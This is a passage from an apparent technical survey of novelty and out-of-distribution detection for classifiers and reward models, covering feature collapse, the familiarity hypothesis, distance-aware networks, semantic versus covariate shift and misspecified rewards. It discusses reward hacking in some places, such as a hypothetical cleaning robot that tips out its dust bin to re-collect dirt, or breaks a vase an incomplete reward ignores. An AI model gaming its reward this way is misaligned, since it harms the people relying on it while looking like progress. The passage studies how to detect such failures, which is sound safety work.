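The best experiments on this use classifiers. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It gave dogs much the same features as cats, so a score based on distance between features barely detected them. The network's confidence might not have helped either, because a second network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

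To find out how much a better detector could achieve, the researchers trained a linear classifier, the oracle, on labelled features of both familiar and new images, which is more help than any real detector gets. The features came from larger networks trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images. But even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

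Other errors occurred even though the features contained the difference. For networks called vision transformers, keeping only the directions most useful for spotting the new images closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But those directions vary between collections of new images, so designers cannot choose them in advance. The robot's features could therefore omit the vase or represent it in a direction that nobody knows to check.

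### What carries over to reward models

The argument about training also applies to reward models, because it does not depend on whether the network predicts a class or a number. It is harder to say how much information reward models discard. Predicting a single reward may require fewer features than distinguishing a thousand classes, although predicting later rewards requires more. The driving agent trained with deep bisimulation provides some direct evidence, since its features placed walls, cars and trucks close together. They might well have placed a pedestrian close to those obstacles too.

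Reward models for language usually start from a pretrained language model, so reward training can discard many features the model already had. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied Llama reward models that learned from a weaker model's judgements of answers in HelpSteer3, a collection of preference data. The researchers froze each model's features and trained a linear classifier on them to predict the dataset's own preference labels. With ANCHOR, a training method that preserves more of the pretrained representation, this classifier was 4.12 percentage points more accurate on HelpSteer3 than with the plain method. It was also 4.89 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 points more accurate on UltraFeedback, two datasets it had not trained on.

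Plain training therefore seems to make some information about preferences harder to extract. The test does not show which features were lost, such as an answer's length or whether it is a refusal, and the weaker model's mistakes may explain part of the difference. The test also measures only information that predicts preferences, so it would not show whether properties that people have not yet had reason to care about are disappearing faster, as they could be. InfoRM, in which Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers appear as outliers, is designed to remove such properties.

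### The familiarity hypothesis

Classifiers detect many new objects, which is puzzling if they have no features for those objects. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that classifiers do this mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

A classifier calculates a score called a logit for each class k:

ℓ_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j

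Here z_j is the activation of feature j, and w_kj is the weight of that feature for class k. A common detector classifies an image as novel if its highest logit is low. A cat activates features for fur, ears and whiskers, which together produce a high logit for "cat". A bicycle activates few of them, so no logit is high and the detector classifies the image as novel, even though the network has no feature for bicycles.

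Dietterich and Guyer tested this on a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, compared with about six for images from the other four classes. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to see which features responded to it. Across 857 photographs of new objects, changes in the features that normally support a familiar class accounted for virtually all the variation in novelty score.

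The hypothesis also predicts that the highest logit should work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which does not select the features relevant to each class. The AUROCs agree:

| Source of familiar and new classes | Highest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.635 |
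| ImageNet, harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.515 |

A detector of this kind should raise false alarms when something hides a familiar object. Blurring the familiar objects in the photographs reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The detector should also miss a new object beside a familiar one, since the familiar object still activates all the usual features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest scoring each object separately in such cases.

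*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) points out that new images produce weaker activations in some networks and stronger ones in others. Missing features are therefore a good explanation of the experiments above, but probably not of every detector.

Reward models may not provide even this signal. Training a classifier raises one logit for every training image, so an image without a high logit is unusual, but reward training does nothing similar. If none of the cleaning robot's dirt features are active, that only means the room is clean. A room with a vase and 20 grams of dirt can activate the same dirt features as any other room with 20 grams, so no expected activation is missing. This is an inference from how the two kinds of network learn, and it needs testing.

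### Extreme values and new features

Reward-trained features are better at revealing an extreme value of something they represent. Dietterich and Guyer illustrate this kind of outlier with Fisher's measurements of irises. If a detector is trained only on the species versicolor and virginica, flowers of a third species, setosa, stand out because petal length is one of the measurements and their petals are much shorter. If Fisher had recorded only sepal length, many setosa flowers would have fallen within the range of the other two species.

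The robot's features have to represent dirt, so an unusual amount, such as two kilograms, can move them far from their training values. The dirt is like the short petals, while the vase is more like a flower that differs in something nobody measured.

VIBES rescales every feature vector to the same length, which can hide even extreme values. If every feature of a room doubled, the room would look unchanged. Rescaling may help filter out distractions, but a detector that has to notice unusual amounts should also record the original length.

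Dietterich and Guyer compare the lack of a feature to an experiment that Blakemore and Cooper published in 1970. The experimenters raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. When they shook a rod in front of two of the cats, one from each group, each cat played with the rod when it matched the orientation of the lines the cat had grown up with and ignored it otherwise.

### Training on more than the task

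Giving a network more to predict can make it keep more features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 classes plus 80 auxiliary ones, but used only the logits for the original ten to detect novelty. Adding the auxiliary classes raised the AUROC for detecting ten further classes from 0.757 to 0.886. Richer features did not make every detector good, since the Mahalanobis distance on the same features reached an AUROC of only 0.588.

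The cleaning robot could similarly learn to name the objects in a room as well as predict its reward. Its features might then distinguish a vase from a chair, and an unfamiliar coat stand could set off an alarm. But if the robot also learned to label wall colours, new paint would cause false alarms again.

Training on examples of novelty depends even more on the designers' choices. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

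They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a large set of other images. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A robot trained this way might become uncertain about ordinary dirt under dim lamps, and a detector based on that uncertainty would raise an alarm.

### Two-sided Lipschitz constraints

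Another repair is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch differences between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the condition as

K_L d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U d_I(x₁, x₂)

Here d_I is the distance between two inputs, d_F is the distance between their features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents feature collapse. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing very large changes in the features, which could make the network unreliable.

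The usual implementation combines residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch their input. Suppose a block calculates h(x) = x + g(x), and g changes distances by a factor of at most α, where α is below 1. Then

(1 − α)‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x₁ − x₂‖

With α = 0.5, one block keeps at least half of the distance between any two inputs. Ten blocks are guaranteed to keep only 0.5¹⁰ of it, or about a thousandth, so two inputs can still become almost indistinguishable. The guarantee also fails where a network reduces the number of dimensions, as most image networks do.

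Mukhoti and colleagues trained a constrained network on CIFAR-10 and measured density in its features. The AUROC was 0.979 for house numbers and 0.913 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.944 and 0.894 for the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. The two methods also differ in their scoring rule, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested how well their detector identified CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and similar changes, counting an alarm as a success even if the classifier still recognized the object.

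The constraint brings back false alarms because it preserves distances whether or not they matter to the reward. Suppose green paint changes 60% of the pixels and a vase changes 1%, by the same amount per pixel. The paint then causes a change √60, or about 7.7, times as large in Euclidean distance, so the lower bound on the response to the paint is also about 7.7 times as large.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, prove that a network's uncertainty estimates can be the best possible in the worst case only if the network can measure how far an input is from its training data. But they assume a distance that reflects meaningful differences. For two sentences, it should measure the difference in meaning rather than the number of changed words. For the robot, it would have to give the vase more weight than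 the paint, and the detector lacked the information needed to do that.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested the constraint in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. It reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, and improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits. It did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. It also made networks less accurate when the appearance of familiar classes changed. For example, a network trained on ordinary digits did worse on coloured ones when the constraint forced it to encode colour. A cleaning robot with this constraint might raise an alarm at green walls and also clean less well in rooms that have them.

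### Reconstruction and earlier layers

One could instead require the features to contain enough information to rebuild the image. The training loss then becomes

L = L_task + λ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where g rebuilds the image from the features f(x), and λ sets the importance of doing so. Charpentier and colleagues found that this did not prevent feature collapse. In toy examples, some features that the task did not need still collapsed completely. Networks trained on ordinary digits became more accurate on coloured ones, but there was no such gain on more complex images, and detection did not improve.

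A likely reason is that reconstruction gives more weight to walls than to small objects such as a vase, as it does in an autoencoder. The false alarms for paint and lighting would then return before the vase became detectable. The robot-arm comparison from the previous section fits this explanation, because the background affected the features of DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, far more than those of VIBES.

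In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) measure novelty at an earlier layer of the trained network, without changing the network. Their example is a network trained on cats and dogs that labels a mouse as a cat. The mouse's features differ from a cat's in the middle of the network but are nearly the same at the end.

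To choose a layer, they divide the variation within classes by the total variation:

tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_T)

Σ_W and Σ_T are the covariance matrices within classes and overall, and the trace, tr, adds up the variances. If the variances add up to 1 within classes and 4 overall, the ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_T) is 0.25. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapse. The method uses the layer with a ratio above 0.2 where assigning each image to the nearest class average gives the highest accuracy. It matched or beat methods that require retraining.

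A reward model has no classes, so its designers would need a substitute, such as groups of rooms with similar rewards. Rooms in the same group differ in paint, lighting and furniture, so a layer that preserves this variation can respond to new lamps as well as to a vase.

### Scoring what the encoding leaves unexplained

The repairs so far try to find or create features that contain the novelty. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for it in the part of the input that the network did not use. They add two scores:

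A(x) = F(x) + w G(x)

F is the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and w sets the weight of the second score, G. To calculate G, they use a B-cos network, whose entire calculation for a given input reduces to a single linear map. This map provides an explanation e(x), a pattern showing which parts of the input produced the output. The second score is

G(x) = 1 − cos(e(x), x)

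where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is zero if the explanation points in the same direction as the input, and it rises as more of the input remains unexplained.

Suppose three numbers measure the amounts of dirt, vase and green paint in the robot's camera image, and the robot's explanation is (1, 0, 0) because only dirt affects the reward. An ordinary room, (3, 0, 0), scores 0. A room with a small vase, (3, 0.3, 0), scores about 0.005. A green room, (3, 0, 4), scores 0.4. The vase affects the score, which it would not do if the features contained only dirt, but the paint affects it about 80 times as much.

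On eight image benchmarks, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953, versus 0.938 for the next-best method. Adding G reduced missed anomalies by about 40% in three of the tests, although the researchers set the thresholds knowing the correct answers.

G was calculated on the input itself for small defects in manufactured products, at a middle layer for very different objects, and at a late layer for similar ones. The choice of layer determines which false alarms return. At the input, new paint and dimmer lamps leave much of the picture unexplained. A late layer may ignore those changes, but it may also have lost the information about the vase.

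### Recovering features that the weights suppress

A feature can reach the last layer and still have almost no effect on the output. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis. A classifier gives a feature a small weight for any class it is irrelevant to, so unusual activity in that feature barely changes the class's logit.

COSTARR, their method, looks at the features both before and after the weights act on them. If F(x) is the list of features and W_j is the list of weights for class j, multiplying the two entry by entry gives H_j. The method joins F and H_j into one long list, C_j, and compares it with the average list μ_j for correctly classified training images of that class. The final score is

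S(x) = λ(x) · ½(1 + cos(C_j(x), μ_j))

where j is the class with the highest logit, and λ(x) is that logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low score marks the input as new.

For one ImageNet class, familiar images had an average logit of 8.96, and the new images that the network most confidently mistook for that class averaged 8.14. The two groups' COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369. COSTARR also had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of five networks and four sets of new images. Accuracy here covered both naming familiar objects and rejecting new ones.

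Most of the benefit seems to come from simply looking at the unweighted features. On NINCO, a set of new images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet, a version that used only F scored 0.681 with the network ResNet-50, and the full method scored 0.699. With the larger network Hiera-H, the figures were 0.809 and 0.812. (These are areas under a curve that combines correct classification with false acceptance of new images.)

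COSTARR tends to reject familiar images that the network misclassifies, because it compares them with the average for the wrong class. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that these rejections can be useful, since a misclassification may cause trouble later. An alarm would likewise be useful when the cleaning robot misjudges the dirt in an ordinary room.

A reward model's last layer also multiplies features by weights, so one could adapt the idea by comparing its weighted and unweighted features with their training averages. Suppose a feature that responds to vases has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01. It adds only 0.05 to the predicted reward but could stand out among the unweighted features. A feature for green paint with the same activation and weight would stand out just as much. The small weights show that neither feature matters much to the designed reward, but not which one matters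 to the intended reward.

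## Semantic and covariate shift as a model of what matters

To test whether a detector can tell a vase from green paint, researchers need many examples of changes already labeled as relevant or harmless. Such datasets are rare for agents but common in image classification, where researchers distinguish semantic shifts, which introduce new classes, from covariate shifts, which alter the appearance of familiar ones. *T-QPM* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, for which an elephant is a semantic shift and a photograph of a dog with added noise is a covariate shift.

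This suggests an analogy in which the class label corresponds to the reward, the elephant to the vase, and the noise to the paint. If the analogy holds, experiments on classifiers can show how well features trained on a task separate relevant changes from harmless ones.

### Definitions

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define both shifts for images x and labels y. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the relation between images and labels does not:

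P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) and P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x)

In a semantic shift, the test labels do not overlap with the training labels:

Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅

Definitions of semantic shift vary. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. Under a literal reading, only the correct labels change, so no detector could notice the shift from the images. The paper's tests, however, use photographs of new classes, which do look different.

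The first definition also causes problems if we replace the label y with the intended reward r. The designers would have disliked a broken vase during training as much as they do now, so P(r|x) has not changed, and the broken vase counts as a covariate shift. The informal distinction between changes that preserve the label and changes that alter it still carries over, with nuisance shifts being those that preserve the intended reward.

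### New classes and familiar sketches

Earlier collections of new classes often came from different sources than the training photographs, so a detector could succeed by detecting the difference in style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took their new classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They removed classes that overlapped with those 1,000 or that people could not tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 new classes.

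They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors, with new classes as positives and different versions of the familiar classes as negatives. Maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its top class, and ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from their usual directions.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artworks, toys and similar | Sketches |
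|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

The nearest-neighbour detector scored a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of a new one in about 74% of pairs. All nine detectors did worse than chance on sketches and artworks.

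Classifiers may often misread sketches, and an alarm would be useful when they do, so the researchers also looked only at images that the classifier had labeled correctly. They set each threshold so that the detector caught 75% of the new classes. Maximum softmax probability still wrongly flagged 18% of the ordinary photographs, 54% of the corrupted ones and 42% of the artworks. ViM wrongly flagged 22%, 85% and 69%, respectively.

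A small change to a photograph can make a detector rate it as much less familiar, even when the classifier still recognizes the object. Three newer detectors rated a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed in slightly, the classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM now rated the photograph as more familiar than only 62% of the new-class images.

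The researchers also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. They expected an AUROC of about 0.5, and the new classes did score near that. Blurred photographs, however, looked novel, and noisy ones looked more familiar than ordinary photographs. Part of a detector's response to appearance can therefore come from the structure of the network rather than from anything it has learned. (This is a weaker objection to detectors that compare an image's features with those of the training images, since they have a standard of familiarity even in an untrained network.)

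Task-trained features can cause false alarms as well as misses. Training only on photographs does not teach a network to treat a sketch like a photograph, just as training between white walls does not teach a robot to ignore green ones.

The results also cast doubt on earlier progress. ViM beat maximum softmax probability by 4.3 percentage points on OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from another source, but this advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. The researchers noticed that ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, which were more common in OpenImage-O.

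### Counting altered images as familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) had already built this concern into a test in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their full-spectrum setting counts altered images of known classes as familiar, so a detector loses points for flagging them. In one of three benchmarks, a network learns handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The familiar test images include digits from another handwriting collection and photographed house numbers, while the new images include letters and clothing.

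On the usual test, which leaves out the altered digits, the energy score, which combines all of a classifier's logits into one number, separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.997. Adding the altered digits lowered the AUROC to 0.255. A score that used only the averages and spreads of the first layer's features, which mostly reflect style, reached 0.998 on the usual test, so a detector could pass that test without recognizing digits.

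Their remedy, SEM, assumes that an image's content x_s and style x_n are independent, much as Ren and colleagues assumed for content and background. It estimates the density of the network's final features x, which contain both, and divides out the style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n) ≈ log p(x_s)

A low score marks an image as new. In the full-spectrum test, SEM separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.967. It was less reliable in a benchmark that counts chest X-rays from other hospitals as familiar. There it reached 0.995 for CT scans but only 0.525 for CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, even though these hardly resemble X-rays.

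The digit test is also harsh in counting an alarm for a misread house number as a mistake. House numbers make up more than half of its familiar images, and a small network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many of them.

### Shifts in degrees

Both tests sort images into two groups, but the border between them can be arbitrary. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare drawing it to deciding how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Instead of sorting the images, they measure how far each one has shifted in content and, separately, in style.

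Their method uses CLIP, which places images and captions in the same feature space. They learn a rotation of this space from captions that vary either the object or the style, so that half of the features capture content and the other half capture style. An image's shift in each half is its distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph. This gives eight levels of content shift and eight of style shift.

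On real images, content shift affected detection more than style shift. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector rose by about 6.6 percentage points per level of content shift and fell by about 2.2 points per level of style shift. Most other detectors showed the same pattern, though GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, gained only 1.3 points per level of content shift. On generated images with more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors flagged images as novel because of their style.

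This is somewhat reassuring after the sketches, but less than it seems, because the benchmark counts every shifted image as a positive and only ordinary ImageNet photographs as negatives. It measures how style affects the detection of new content, but not how often a familiar object in an unfamiliar style causes a false alarm.

### Results with newer models

The problem persists in larger models. *ΔEnergy* (2025) reports that the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark extended the full-spectrum setting to ImageNet and to models such as CLIP and DINOv2. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, in this setting, its new method did about as well as comparable ones and an older method, ASH, did best.

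*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) found that severe image corruption lowered the energy score's average AUROC for detecting new classes from 0.898 to 0.684 on Swin-T and from 0.848 to 0.612 on ViT-Tiny, both transformer networks. The paper's own method, which adapts as test images arrive, beat the best alternative by 12 percentage points on corrupted images with CLIP.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly hard test in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used CLIP and treated 314 ImageNet classes as familiar, but showed them only in altered forms, including sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs. The images to be detected as unfamiliar were ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes. Fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.690.

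Their own detector reached 0.796. It uses a language model to list the visible parts of each familiar object, such as the handle and rim of a cup, then checks whether those parts are present and arranged correctly. A sketched cup keeps its handle and rim, which probably explains the improvement. But with a threshold that accepted 95% of the altered familiar images, the detector missed 58% of the new classes. The full version processes only about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for a simple CLIP detector, so it would be slow for a moving robot.

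Another approach is to report what kind of shift has occurred and let a person decide whether it matters. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that a single score is not enough, in general, to identify the kind of shift. If different inputs can receive the same score, different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

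Their alternative, DISC, adds various amounts of noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. It then compares the original and denoised images on several measures, including pixel error, structure and texture, and keeps the results as a list. The researchers trained a small network on labelled examples to identify the kind of shift from this list. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the network was right 62% of the time using DISC's list and 34% using the scores of ten ordinary detectors together. With CIFAR-10, the two inputs worked about equally well, at 71%.

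### Where the analogy breaks

Even a detector that perfectly distinguished semantic from covariate shift would help only if new classes mattered and changes of appearance did not. Neither is reliably true for the cleaning robot. An unfamiliar coat stand against the wall is a new class, but the robot can clean around it without changing the intended reward. A wet floor is in the same class as a dry one and differs mainly in shine and reflections, but the intended reward falls if the robot drives through the water and leaves dirty streaks across the room. A detector such as SEM, which tries to cancel out style, might cancel out the wetness too.

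Whether a shift is semantic or covariate also depends on the labels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle", so a cat is a new class for it. If the same training images were labeled "animal" and "vehicle", the cat would be a familiar class with a new appearance. To limit this ambiguity, they excluded from their collection every class that a broader reading of ImageNet's labels might cover.

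Rewards have the same ambiguity, since training rooms without vases fit a reward with a vase penalty as well as one without it. A room with a vase is something new if the reward includes the penalty, and otherwise an ordinary room with an extra obstacle. An agent's designers can't leave out such cases, as the makers of a benchmark can.

Reward also differs from a label in being a quantity. Semantic shift is defined by labels that never occurred in training, but a change can matter a great deal and still produce a reward that did occur. Suppose the robot collects 40 grams of dirt and breaks a vase, which the designers consider as bad as losing 20 points. Ignoring time, the intended reward is 20, which was common in training. Collecting two kilograms of dirt would give 2,000 points, which never occurred. A detector of new reward values would therefore flag the large amount of dirt but not the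 broken vase, even if it were given the exact intended reward. Long and colleagues' graded levels suit rewards better than two groups do, though someone would still have to decide how large a loss should trigger an alarm.

Finally, a classifier labels one image at a time, while an agent's reward can depend on a whole sequence. Suppose the robot repeatedly tips out its dust bin and sweeps the dirt up again. Every image may look familiar, and the designed reward rises each time, but the office gets no cleaner. Sorting single images into new and familiar classes would not reveal this.

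The classification experiments still show that training on a task does not by itself make a network's features insensitive to harmless changes, even when researchers have defined "harmless" as clearly as they can. They are much less useful for deciding which changes should count as harmless.

### Flagging failures instead

Failure detection, a rival approach, drops the distinction between new classes and new appearances. An alarm is correct if the classifier gets the input wrong, whatever the reason. A sketch should trigger an alarm only if the classifier mislabels it. Inputs from new classes always count as failures, because the classifier has no correct label for them.

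This definition changes which detectors score well. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky rescored the same detectors with misclassified images and new classes as positives and correctly classified images as negatives. When the familiar images were sketches, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.768, ViM had 0.647 and nearest neighbours had 0.472. Maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the detectors, came first in every such comparison.

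The goals of finding new classes and finding failures can conflict. On ordinary photographs, the highest logit was 0.7 percentage points better than maximum softmax probability at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding failures. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically. The highest logit's small advantage came from giving more familiar scores to ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, but a safety monitor should give those images less familiar scores.

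Experiments with lighting show why detecting failures can be more useful than detecting categories of change. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen and took 202,000 pictures of them with different lamps and camera settings. Every picture kept its original label, so all the changes were covariate shifts, but some pictures were so badly exposed that their content was invisible. For one network, switching the lamps off changed accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when the manual camera settings stayed the same, but only about 2 points with automatic exposure.

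No single judgment about "dimmer light" would be right for all these pictures. When the researchers judged detectors by whether the classifier was right, maximum softmax probability tracked accuracy fairly well. ViM was the best of the five detectors at finding new classes, but it scored many pictures as familiar when accuracy was close to zero. The pictures show a flat screen, so they leave out effects such as lamplight reflecting off a wet floor.

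For an agent, a failure could mean that it earns much less than it should. The cost-based detector by Farid and colleagues already follows this idea and comes with guaranteed limits on both false alarms and misses, but only for the costs that the designers wrote down. The verdict on each change depends on which reward defines a failure:

| What happens | New class? | Failure by the designed reward? | Failure by the intended reward? |
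|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cleans normally between green walls | No | No | No |
| The robot misses dirt because the lamps are very dim | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot cleans around an unfamiliar coat stand | Yes | No | No |
| The robot leaves dirty streaks on a wet floor but collects the usual amount of dirt | No | No | Yes |
| The robot knocks over a vase | Yes | No | Yes |

Failure by the intended reward gives the right answer in every row, almost by definition. A classifier's designers can train and test a failure detector because they have the correct labels, whereas the cleaning robot's designers have only the designed reward.

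## Features the designed reward never mentions

Leaving the vase out of the reward causes two problems. A robot that maximizes the designed reward will break the vase whenever that helps it collect dirt faster, and the offices where the designers tested the reward provide no evidence about how much a vase matters. Harm therefore tends to involve features the reward doesn't mention, which are also the ones a reward-trained representation is most likely to drop.

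### What an optimizer gives up

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L attributes that people care about. People's utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 stops all the attributes from being high at once, because C also rises with each of them. The lowest possible value of attribute i is b_i. The designed reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

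Their first theorem states that if optimization settles at a state s*, then every unmentioned attribute k has reached its minimum:

s*_k = b_k

To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute ended above its minimum. Lowering it a little would loosen the constraint and leave room to raise an attribute that the reward does mention. This would increase the designed reward, so the optimizer had not finished.

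Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, none of which can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the designed reward counts only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, utility starts at 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at 0. The designed reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the reward included.

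A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds and some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, optimizing any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to u or below, for any u. Compactness is also necessary, because without it some incomplete reward can be fully optimized while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

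The cleaning robot fits the first theorem better than the second. Steering around a vase takes time that the robot could spend cleaning, so protecting the vase competes with removing dirt. But a vase can break only once, which limits the loss. Leaving the wall colour alone takes no time from cleaning, so the robot has no reason to change it. The theorems also assume an agent that optimizes as far as the world allows, and a slow cleaning robot may never get near that limit.

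The first theorem implies that optimization pushes attributes omitted from the designed reward to extreme values. This makes the change easy to detect in a representation that includes those attributes, but in the designed reward itself it looks like steady improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the agent can do no such damage if it holds all unmentioned attributes at their starting values and the designed reward is correct for the others. They admit this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. If the agent works slowly enough for people to react, they can also keep revising the reward as the world changes, but they have to notice which attributes are changing.

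Writing a longer reward function does not help much either. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a reward that is safe for a highly capable agent must carry at least d/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest average chance the agent has of bringing about any one outcome if it tries, where the average is over the environments it might face, and d grows as good outcomes become rarer. If d is 2 bits and p is one in a million, the designers must supply at least two million bits. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is too pessimistic for similar objects such as vases and glass bowls. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but the researchers argue that the number of bits required could still be prohibitive.

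### Why testing says nothing about lava

Inverse reward design, the method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that treats a designed reward as evidence, shows exactly what the designers' tests leave open. Their robot crosses a grid of terrain. The reward for a path ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts the features along the path, such as cells of grass, and w holds a weight for each feature. The designers write down weights w̃ after seeing how the robot behaves in a training world. The method assumes that they are more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by the intended weights w:

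P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the paths that the robot takes in the training world when it follows w̃. A larger β means more skilful designers. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the weights that the designers could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of intended weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose one feature counts lava cells and the training world has none. Every path there has a lava count of zero, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). Changing that weight therefore doesn't change the likelihood. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the lava weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

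This holds for any β, so even perfect designers provide no information about lava, whatever weight they gave it. A designed weight of zero means only that the training world gave them no reason to choose another number.

### Three possible weights for lava

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −20, 0 and 8. The target is worth 10 points, and each cell of dirt is worth −1. In the training world, the designers choose between two rewards. One leads to a path worth 6 points and the other to a path worth 4, whichever lava weight is right. With β = 1, the probability that they choose the better reward is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 0.88, for all three lava weights. Their choice therefore leaves the probability of each weight at one third.

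After deployment, the robot can take a short path over three cells of dirt and one of lava, or a long path over eight cells of dirt.

| Path | Lava weight −20 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 8 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across lava | −13 | 7 | 15 | 3 | −13 |
| Long, around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that takes a designed weight of 0 literally chooses the short path, because 7 is more than 2. So does a robot that maximizes the average, since averaging treats the lava weight as if it were known to be −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use worst-case planning. Their robot draws a set of plausible weights from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest minimum reward:

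ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ)

Here it takes the long path.

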